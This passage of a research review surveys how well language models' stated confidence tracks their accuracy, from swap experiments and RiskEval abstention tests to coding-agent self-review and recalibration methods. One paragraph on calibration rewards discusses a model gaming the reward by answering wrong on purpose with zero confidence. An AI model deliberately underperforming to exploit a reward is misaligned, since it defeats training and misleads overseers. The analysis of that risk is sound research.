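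Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found a closer link between the stated number and an internal estimate. They gave Gemma 3 27B, a larger model, trivia questions with its own answers and asked it to rate its confidence in each answer. Their experiments focused on the line break directly after the answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at that point cannot depend on the later request for a rating.

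The activations at the line break nevertheless influenced the rating. When the researchers copied them from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence, the rating dropped, even though the question and answer text stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it. Both shifts were larger than those from control swaps between questions of similar confidence. The rating also reflects more than the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%.

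The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Miao and Ungar's models predicted whether they could solve a problem before attempting it, while Gemma evaluated an existing answer. A developer who wants a confidence number for a particular output needs the second kind of estimate.

### Learned phrasing or a noisy report

Researchers interpret such findings in two ways. The first is that a stated confidence is learned phrasing. People rarely hedge when they write about capital cities, so a model trained on their text will say it is 95% sure that Canberra is Australia's capital, whether or not it tends to get capitals right. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that models have learned how people express confidence but not how often people who do so are right. This is a position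 paper from a company that promotes a rival type of model, and it contains no new experiment on this point. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes earlier research on phrases such as "I'm sure", which also suggests that models imitate their training text.

On the other reading, the stated number is a noisy report of a real internal estimate. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that probes on a forecasting model recovered a well-calibrated signal that the model's stated probabilities distorted. It describes the overconfidence as "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". Lin, Hilton and Evans also argued against imitation as the explanation, because GPT-3's difficulties with arithmetic are so unlike a person's that copying human expressions of doubt would not have produced useful numbers.

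The swap experiment is the best evidence for an internal estimate of confidence, because a number that reflected only phrasing should depend on the words in the prompt, and those did not change. But a real internal estimate can still be a poor guide to correctness. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues examined Gemma's activations just before it answered hard factual questions. The activations explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% in calibrated token-level confidence, but they separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. Even a perfect report of that estimate would therefore be of little use for finding errors.

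Both readings may be partly right. An internal estimate could determine which of two questions gets the higher number, while learned phrasing determines whether the numbers cluster around 60% or 90%. This fits Miao and Ungar's comparison of base and instruction-tuned models, in which the tuned models were more overconfident. The confidence direction found in the base models still moved the tuned models' stated numbers up and down. If this explanation is right, a developer has more reason to trust the order of a model's stated confidences than the numbers themselves.

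### Whether models act on their stated confidence

A stated confidence would be more credible if it also predicted what the model does. RiskEval, a test that Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, lets a model answer a question or abstain. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs λ points, and abstaining scores 0. With confidence c, answering earns c − (1 − c)λ on average, so the model should answer only if

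c ≥ λ ÷ (1 + λ)

The confidence threshold for answering is 0.5 if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, 0.91 if it is 10, and 0.99 if it is 100. A model with 80% confidence in the answer "Canberra" should therefore answer when the penalty is 1 and abstain when it is 10 or 100.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, with penalties from 0.1 to 100. Across this range, the models answered almost every question and their stated confidence barely changed. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 0.51 under penalties of 10 or more, far below the threshold for answering, but its choices matched the rule only 19% of the time.

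The researchers then applied the rule on the models' behalf, using each model's stated confidence to decide whether its answer counted. GPT-5-nano's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004, and Gemini-3-Flash's rose from −0.517 to −0.169. Wang and colleagues take the gains as a sign that the stated numbers contain useful information that the models do not use. But the gains came from answering less, and never answering would score exactly 0, which is better than any of the ten models achieved on this exam even with the rule.

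Pal and colleagues compared confidence with actions in seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first test, a model gave its probability for a future event and then bet on the event at market odds. A model that gives 60% when the market price implies 45% should bet on "yes". Each model bet on the side implied by its own probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side more than half the time. Most of the models had handled a practice bet on a fair coin correctly, so they could do the arithmetic. Learning from the market price doesn't explain the reversals either, because a forecaster who moves partway from 60% towards 45% should bet less, but still on "yes". However, Pal and colleagues prompted the models to form a new estimate when betting, and that estimate may have differed from the first.

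The other tests gave milder results. Models given a search tool that returned reliable answers generally searched more when their confidence was low, but Mistral's stated confidence was almost unrelated to how often it searched. When a user said an answer was wrong, most models defended confident answers somewhat more often than doubtful ones. This test used token-level confidence and agreement among samples instead of a stated number.

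Good calibration did not guarantee that a model's confidence matched its actions. Averaged over the tests, verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.127, far better than the 0.428 for token-level confidence. But it matched the models' actions less well, with a consistency score of 0.36 against 0.47 on a scale from −1 to 1. Agreement among samples did best on both measures, but the comparison is not quite fair because Pal and colleagues used agreement only in the user-challenge test and only with the three open models.

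Kumaran, Daw and colleagues present the main evidence on the other side. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without an option to abstain and then with one. In the second round, they warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer and told it to be cautious. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and its token-level confidence from the first round predicted which ones much better than question difficulty did. Adding verbalized confidence improved these predictions in all four models they analysed, although it was worse than token-level confidence at identifying wrong answers.

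The researchers also pushed Gemma's activations towards low confidence, which made it abstain on 66.5% of questions, and towards high confidence, which cut this to 7.0%. The model's internal confidence therefore affects whether it answers, at least when the prompt encourages caution.

RiskEval is a harder test because the model has to work out from a penalty how much confidence is enough to answer, and then change its behaviour to match. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues removed the first step by stating the threshold in the prompt. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was much too cautious. When its confidence was 80% and the stated threshold was only 46%, it still abstained about half the time. Gemma hardly reacted to the same instruction, but when the researchers tried 20 paraphrases written by another model, 13 of them led Gemma to abstain on more than 80% of questions at the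 highest threshold.

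## How well calibrated are language models on hard tasks and long jobs?

A confidence number is most useful when a language model might well fail, for example on exam questions near the limit of its ability or on a programming job with many steps. On such tasks, models usually report far more confidence than their accuracy justifies, although they often report too little on easy tasks.

### Hard and easy questions

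Michael and colleagues measured both errors in a preregistered study, committing to their main analyses in advance. They gave six sets of questions to 11 models released between early 2024 and mid-2025, and asked each model for the probability that each of its answers was correct. The models' average confidence was 88%, but only 79% of their answers were correct.

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy varied greatly between question sets. On logic puzzles from the law school admission test, GPT-4o's average stated confidence was 86%, but only 36% of its answers were right. On reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test, OpenAI's o3 had an average stated confidence of 76%, and 98% of its answers were right. Ten of the 11 models were underconfident on the reading questions.

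Whether a question set is hard depends on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 97% of the same logic puzzles with an average confidence of 98%. OpenAI's o3 also solved 97%, but its average stated confidence was only 82%, so it was underconfident on puzzles where GPT-4o was badly overconfident. These results cover only 86 questions, because the researchers kept only those that every model had answered in a usable format.

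In another set, the models rated ready-made answers, about half of them deliberately false. This resembles the job of a model that reviews finished work. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the answers an average confidence of 96%, although only 52% were correct. o3, a model of the same generation, averaged 54%.

### LifeEval

With ordinary question sets, researchers can estimate a model's chance of being right only from many answers, and the hard questions differ from the easy ones in subject as well as difficulty. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to study difficulty without these problems. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

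American life tables, which list the risk of dying at each age, supply the true probability:

p = Σ S(i) × q(i), for every age i from (guess − r) to (guess + r)

Here r is the permitted error in years, S(i) is the chance that a person of that sex who has reached the given age lives to age i, and q(i) is the chance that someone aged i dies at that age. Suppose that 3% of men who reach 25 die at each of the ages 77, 78 and 79. A guess of 78 with a permitted error of one year then has a 9% chance of being right, so a reported confidence of 35% is 26 points too high.

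With a permitted error of one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a permitted error of 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Their confidence rose as the questions became easier, but by less than the true probability did.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better calibrated than chat models. Their average ECE on LifeEval was 0.037, against 0.150 for the chat models, and their stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, against 0.48. Michael and colleagues also found that overconfidence grew more slowly with difficulty in the reasoning models. When the best achievable probability fell by ten points, overconfidence rose by 1.7 points in the reasoning models and by 7.3 points in the chat models. For Claude Haiku 3 it rose by almost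 exactly ten points, which means the model's confidence hardly responded to difficulty.

Memorization could explain part of this advantage, because the life tables are public. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to search the models' explanations for specific table values. It found strong evidence of them in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. But it found such evidence in only one of 751 answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7, another reasoning model. That model's ECE was still 0.040, less than half that of the best chat model.

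### Model size and reasoning effort

In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 later models and settings, released between spring 2025 and early 2026, on a harder test of 200 multiple-choice questions. They kept the questions private so that no model could have trained on them. A quarter of the questions are spatial puzzles, a quarter are exact calculations, and a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest ask for details that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

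Somebody who guesses among four options and always states 25% is perfectly calibrated and has an expected Brier score of

0.25 × (0.25 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0.25 − 0)² = 0.1875

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the guesser.

A model can have a worse Brier score than the guesser and still report informative confidence. A model that is right with frequency a and always states a as its confidence has a Brier score of a × (1 − a). This is 0.1875 for the guesser but 0.22 for a model that is right 67% of the time, because it is easier to predict whether the guesser will be wrong. The last column of the table gives this constant-confidence score for each model's accuracy.

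| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

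Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same Brier score. Gemini was right more often, but Claude's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.1 scored worse than the guesser, but better than it would have if it had always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored much better if it had stated 55% confidence every time.

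Larger models were generally better calibrated than smaller ones from the same family and generation. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.145, where lower is better. Newer Claude models also improved on older ones, and Opus's score fell from 0.191 to 0.149 to 0.103 over three releases. Both patterns had exceptions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both older Gemini 2.5 models, and the small GPT-5 Nano, at 0.133, did slightly better than the full GPT-5 at low reasoning effort.

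More reasoning effort helped up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort, and the last two are too close to separate with three runs each. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the benefit depends on the task. For two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the ECE by 5.5% on graduate-level science questions. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult short factual questions, accuracy hardly rose and the ECE increased.

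A plausible reason is that thinking longer can fix a faulty calculation but cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. Mei and colleagues found that on such questions, deeper reasoning made the models more confident in their wrong answers. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports a similar problem in a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was substantially less calibrated on logic problems after working through them than before.

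### Coding agents that review their own work

An agent is a language model that carries out a job in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. The agents used three models from around the end of 2025. A solution, or patch, counted as working if it passed automated tests.

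For each task, another copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began and again after reading the finished patch. It could search the code but could not run the tests. One variant of the final review used a prompt with instructions to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
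| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after bug-finding review | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after bug-finding review | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Every average prediction was at least 20 points too high. The estimates also barely separated patches that worked from patches that failed. For GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC runs from 0.46 to 0.70, which includes the 0.5 expected from chance.

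Reading the finished patch did not improve this ranking. For all three models, the AUROC was slightly higher before the work than after ordinary review. The differences are too small to be reliable with 100 tasks, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from what makes the task difficult. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success because it might not find the exact name of a browser setting. It raised the estimate to 82% after reading a patch that looked sound, but the patch failed.

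A second opinion from another company's model would not have helped much. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, counting any estimate above 50% as a predicted success. Only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

### Recalibration without discrimination

Kaddour and colleagues then corrected GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews with Platt scaling, which replaces each score s with

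1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

The constants a and b come from fitting this curve to scores with known outcomes. The correction lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. But as long as a is positive, the correction doesn't change how the scores rank the patches, so the AUROC stays at 0.58.

Correcting the overconfidence requires lowering the average score from 73% to about 35%. Because the original scores are such poor predictors of which patches work, well-calibrated scores can't spread far from that average. They therefore give the developer little information beyond the overall success rate, which the developer already knew from the labelled tasks used for the correction.

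The ECE of 0.01 was also computed on the same 100 tasks. Even if the true success rate were exactly 35%, the share of successes among 100 new tasks would typically differ from it by about four points.

The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by 11 points on working patches and 12 points on failing ones, so the model became more pessimistic without getting better at telling the two apart. The reductions were 8 and 16 points for Claude Opus 4.5, and 5 and 18 points for Gemini 3 Pro. This suggests that those two models did get better at telling working patches from failing ones, although neither difference is statistically significant.

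### Predictions before and during a job

Tests with more tasks do show some ability to distinguish the tasks a model will solve from those it won't. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before trying them. They switched off hidden reasoning so that a model could not solve a task before making its prediction. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed.

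Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones and seemed to discriminate better, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. In a separate test, Barkan and colleagues gave each model nine tasks in a row, chosen so that it could solve half of them, and told it the result of each attempt. Every model was still overconfident by the ninth task, predicting an average success rate above 50%.

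Barkan and colleagues also followed ten models and settings through 499 longer software tasks, asking for a new confidence estimate after every tool use. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they progressed, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their discrimination. Their confidence then gradually rose on the tasks they were failing too, and the improvement disappeared. Reasoning models did no better than the others, although they had a large advantage on LifeEval. This may be because a model can use its reasoning to work out the probability itself on LifeEval, whereas on a software task it mostly reasons about the solution.

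Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell instead when a separate copy of the model read the unfinished work. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below the actual success rate of 27%. But it fell by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. The two experiments used different models and different software tasks, and the agent rated its own work in the other one, so they don't settle whether confidence generally rises or falls during a job. Neither change was a dependable warning of failure.

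Long web searches produced a similar result. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through a search stated an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the searches succeeded. Their confidence was a poor predictor of failure at first and became a much better one just before the end, when most of the time and money had been spent. Changing how the agents were asked for their confidence did not alter this pattern.

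The reliability of a model's confidence also depends on what it is judging. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models on judging their own performance of physical tasks, and AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.93 depending on the model and the question. Every model's confidence was worse at separating correct from incorrect judgements about whether the latest step had changed anything than about how far the task had progressed. Better information may help. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that agents on long specialised tasks overestimated their scores on average, but that more information improved their calibration and lowered their costs.

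### Models from the second half of 2026

More recent models are still overconfident on very hard tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The model then spent almost three weeks working on them. The researchers excluded 13 conjectures that were already settled or had flawed wording.

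The probabilities for the remaining 87 conjectures averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions. The model solved nine, with computer-checked proofs, so the forecast was about six times too high. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas stating 10% for every conjecture would have improved it to about 0.09.

The ranking was much better than the numbers, with an AUROC of 0.71:

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Solved |
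|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures rated 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70, so a mathematician with limited computing time would have done well to start with the higher-rated group. With only nine successes, though, the AUROC is uncertain, and some conjectures were so closely linked that one argument settled several.

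The way the model chose the conjectures probably inflated the gap. If its estimates contain random errors, a list of everything it rates above 50% will include many problems it overrated and leave out those it underrated. Khaitan and colleagues measured confidence on problems the model had picked itself, so the error might be smaller on problems somebody else assigned.

On more ordinary questions, recent models' calibration errors are smaller but still noticeable. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) found that GPT-6 Sol's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 8 to 16 points on medical questions. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated of eight models on the MMLU-Pro exam questions. On MMMU-Pro, which includes questions with images, Claude Sonnet 5's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 points, while the worst model had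 a gap of 60 points.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) asked models, including two from the GPT-6 generation, to decide whether texts contained false or unsupported statements, and found that calibration varied more between datasets than between models. On one type of error, the model gpt-6-luna was right less than half the time at every confidence level from 55% to 95%. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) gave models the unusual task of judging an author's age from a piece of writing. For five of six models, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the judgement was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong.

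Some leading models are also still underconfident on easy tasks. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave leading models from several companies a simple chart-reading quiz. Claude Fable 5 was right 97% of the time and stated an average confidence of 89%. Qwen3.8-Max was right 96% of the time and stated 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was instead overconfident, with 84% accuracy and 98% confidence.

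Sánchez also had the models answer questions from a folder of financial documents. Every model scored above 90% on questions that needed two linked look-ups. When questions needed five look-ups and the folder also held irrelevant documents, the models scored between 38% and 71%. According to Sánchez, the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. An automatic grader produced these accuracy figures, and Sánchez's own audit found that several of the study's conclusions depend on how the grader marks answers.

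Calibration research does not yet seem to cover Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026. The closest evidence concerns consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including a version of Gemini 4, on elementary tasks such as counting the mugs in a picture, with four variants of each task. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their chance of getting all four variants right four times in a row averaged 86%.

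That figure is higher than it would be if mistakes occurred at random. If a model were right on 97% of attempts, and every attempt were independent and equally difficult, it would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The mistakes must therefore cluster on particular tasks, and Kelly and colleagues found that most of them involved visual perception. Stated confidence could in principle flag these tasks in advance, but the exam measures only whether answers are correct and consistent, so its results can't show whether these models' stated confidence would.

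## Does recalibration still work on new kinds of input?

If a model's confidence is wrong by a predictable amount, a developer can correct it. One approach is to fit a correction after training, using outputs already marked as right or wrong. Another is to train the model to report more accurate confidence. Both can work very well on data similar to the data used for fitting or training, but on other data they may help less or even make the confidence less accurate.

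### Three ways to correct a score

The standard corrections are easiest to describe with odds. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, or nine right outputs for every wrong one.

Temperature scaling has one adjustable number, the temperature T. For a single score, it raises the odds to the power 1 ÷ T. At T = 2 this is a square root, so odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, and the score falls from 0.9 to 0.75. A score of 0.5 has odds of 1 to 1, so it stays at 0.5 at any temperature. Temperature scaling therefore can't correct that score if outputs that receive it are right only 30% of the time.

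Platt scaling, which Kaddour and colleagues applied to the coding agents' scores, adds a second number that moves all the scores up or down. In the version for detectors, the corrected score is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a × L + b)))

where L is the natural logarithm of the odds. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.85, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.30 and a score of 0.9 becomes 0.56. If b is zero, the formula reduces to temperature scaling with T = 1 ÷ a.

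Isotonic regression requires only that a higher raw score never gets a lower corrected score. Suppose equal numbers of outputs have scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and 30%, 50%, 40% and 70% of them are right. The two middle groups are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both a score of 0.45. The resulting correction looks like a staircase. It can fit more shapes than the other two methods, but outputs on the same step get the same score.

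All three methods learn how often outputs with a given score were right in the old data. They use only the score, so a pedestrian detection with a score of 0.9 gets the same correction in fog as on a clear day.

### What a changed success rate does to a fitted correction

Recalibration can fail even if the model scores right and wrong outputs as it did before. Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. After recalibration, 400 of the answers have a score of 0.9, and 360 of these are right, so the score is accurate. These 400 answers include 45% of all the right answers (360 of 800) and 20% of all the wrong ones (40 of 200).

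The developer then gives the model 1,000 harder questions, and it gets only 500 right. If right answers are still scored 0.9 as often as before, and wrong answers are too, then 45% of the 500 right answers and 20% of the 500 wrong ones get that score. That makes 225 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so 69% of the answers scored 0.9 are correct, down from 90%.

In general,

new odds = old odds × [new accuracy ÷ (1 − new accuracy)] ÷ [old accuracy ÷ (1 − old accuracy)]

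In the example, overall accuracy falls from 80% (odds of 4 to 1) to 50% (1 to 1). The odds of being correct at every score therefore shrink by a factor of four, so a score that corresponded to odds of 9 to 1 (90%) now corresponds to 2.25 to 1 (about 69%). If accuracy fell to 5%, the same score would correspond to about an 11% chance of being correct. The AUROC doesn't change, as with the pedestrians and lookalikes on the shopping street.

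Platt scaling can make this adjustment exactly by lowering b by the logarithm of four. Temperature scaling can't, because a temperature of 2.7 would lower the 0.9 to 0.69 but leave a score of 0.5 unchanged, when it should now fall to 0.2.

To make the adjustment, the developer has to know the model's accuracy in the new setting. An estimate from 100 labelled answers in that setting would typically be off by about five percentage points. Labelling 100 answers is much less work than fitting a new curve, but the adjustment assumes that the scores for correct answers and the scores for wrong answers are each distributed as before. On a harder task, the model may also give wrong answers higher scores, and then adjusting for accuracy alone will not be enough.

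### Misleading tests of detector corrections

For some years, detector research seemed to show that corrections fitted after training were ineffective or even harmful. In *Towards Improving Calibration in Object Detection Under Domain Shift* (2022), Munir, Khan and colleagues instead proposed calibrating the detector during training. Their method penalizes the gap between the average confidence for each class and how often that class occurs, as well as the gap between a box's confidence and its overlap with the real object.

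Researchers trained a detector called FCOS on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The penalty lowered its D-ECE, the gap between confidence and the share of correct boxes, from 15.1% to 9.4% on familiar scenes and from 18.4% to 5.5% in simulated fog. Temperature scaling raised D-ECE to 25.3% on familiar scenes and 22.7% in fog.

Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, argue that the usual tests of such methods put post-hoc corrections at an unfair disadvantage. The most serious problem is the data used to fit them. Several studies had trained a detector on one collection of images but fitted the correction on another. To measure the effect, Kuzucu and colleagues took Deformable DETR, a detector trained on the everyday photographs in COCO, and fitted isotonic regression twice:

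| Method | D-ECE on COCO |
|---|---|
| No correction | 12.8% |
| Cal-DETR, a training-time method | 8.7% |
| Isotonic regression fitted on Objects365 | 14.2% |
| Isotonic regression fitted on COCO | 1.3% |

The correction fitted on the wrong collection was worse than no correction, while the one fitted on the right collection easily beat Cal-DETR.

They also found that some of the detectors in these comparisons had not been trained for long enough. Cityscapes has about one fortieth as many training images as COCO, but researchers had used COCO's training settings for both. With larger images and four times as much training, plain Deformable DETR's D-ECE on Cityscapes fell from 13.8% to 2.9%. Cal-DETR, which had seemed clearly better, had a D-ECE of 4.0% with the same changes.

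The confidence threshold also affected how the methods compared. The usual tests measure D-ECE on boxes that score at least 0.30 but average precision on the 100 highest-scoring boxes in each image, so the two results describe different sets of detections. In one comparison, Cal-DETR had the lowest D-ECE only at 0.30, and temperature scaling did better at all other thresholds.

### Detector corrections on corrupted, foggy and unfamiliar images

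In their own tests, Kuzucu and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each object class after discarding low-scoring boxes, which would otherwise have dominated the fit. They then chose a new operating threshold to suit the corrected scores. They fitted everything on images of the same kind as the training images.

The table gives their main results for Deformable DETR, as percentages. The measure is a stricter version of the localisation-aware calibration error, in which a box's confidence should equal its overlap (IoU) with the real object, or zero if it matches no object.

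| Test images | No correction | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Cal-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, familiar | 12.7 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 11.6 |
| COCO, corrupted | 14.6 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 13.8 |
| Objects365 photographs | 16.4 | 17.0 | 17.2 | 18.8 |
| Cityscapes, familiar | 20.3 | 9.6 | 9.0 | 21.3 |
| Cityscapes, corrupted | 21.4 | 17.7 | 16.4 | 23.0 |
| Cityscapes, simulated fog | 18.5 | 11.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

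Both corrections helped on corrupted images and in fog, although corruption shrank the gain from isotonic regression on street scenes from about 11 points to 5. Both slightly increased the error on the Objects365 photographs.

The detector performed about equally badly on both sets of images, so their difficulty does not explain why the correction worked on only one. Its overall detection error, which counts false boxes, missed objects and poorly fitting boxes, was 71.5% on the corrupted COCO images and 72.0% on the Objects365 photographs. A developer who knew only how much the error had risen could not have predicted where the correction would work.

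A more likely explanation is that corruption and simulated fog change the pixels but not the scenes or the labels, whereas Objects365 has different photographs, labeled by different people. If so, the fog result is weak evidence about driving in real fog, because the foggy images are clear Cityscapes pictures with fog added by computer.

The failure on Objects365 was also mild. When Kuzucu and colleagues measured the gap between confidence and overlap for each box separately, instead of averaging over boxes with similar scores, isotonic regression still reduced it from 35.8% to 33.3% on these photographs.

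The training-time methods did not transfer any better. Of the five tested on Objects365, the best had an error of 16.3%, almost the same as the uncorrected detector's. Munir and colleagues' penalty lowered the error on familiar street scenes from 20.3% to 16.8% but raised it in fog from 18.5% to 24.4%. This contradicts the large improvement in fog they had reported, although they used a different detector and measure.

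Post-hoc corrections are also practical because they work on detectors that someone else has trained. Across 14 detectors on familiar COCO images, isotonic regression reduced the error from 10.6–34.4% to 6.7–8.9%.

### Rewarding language models for accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward to

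reward = Y − (c − Y)²

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%.

A model might seem able to exploit this reward by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence, which are perfectly calibrated. Damani and colleagues proved that this doesn't pay. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximises its expected reward by stating p, and then earns

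p − p × (1 − p) = p²

on average. This increases with p, so the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right. A deliberate mistake earns 0. The proof does not extend to every proper scoring rule. With the logarithmic score, an honest 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model would do better to fail on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the paragraphs the model needed from many of the examples. They then tested the model on six other question sets, including trivia, science and maths.

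| Method | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary, plus a separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The separate classifier is a second language model trained to predict whether the first one's answers are right. RLCR was better than the alternatives on both HotpotQA and the other question sets, but its calibration error was seven times as large on the other sets. Its ability to rank answers hardly changed.

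Confidence does not always rank right answers above wrong ones as well on new kinds of input. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) trained the newer Qwen3-8B on maths problems and tested it on six sets of factual and reasoning questions. On these questions, RLCR's ECE rose from 0.16 to 0.22 and its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.66. The paper's own method also asks for the model's confidence in its reasoning and uses it as an extra term in the reward. Its ECE rose only from 0.15 to 0.17, but its AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.69, a decline that could not be seen from ECE alone. The AUROC of a separate confidence estimator fell from 0.83 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

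### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can also state its confidence before it answers, so that a system can send a difficult question elsewhere without waiting for the answer. *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CoCA, which rewards a model for predicting the share of its own sampled answers to a question that are correct. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models only on maths and tested them on maths, programming and factual questions.

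This training reduced the ECE of the 7-billion-parameter model's stated confidence from 0.52 to 0.10 on maths, from 0.22 to 0.16 on programming and from 0.58 to 0.26 on factual questions. The improvement carried over, but it was small for programming, where the model already solved most tasks. The 3-billion-parameter model was worse calibrated on programming, with an ECE of 0.28, than on factual questions, where its ECE was 0.14.

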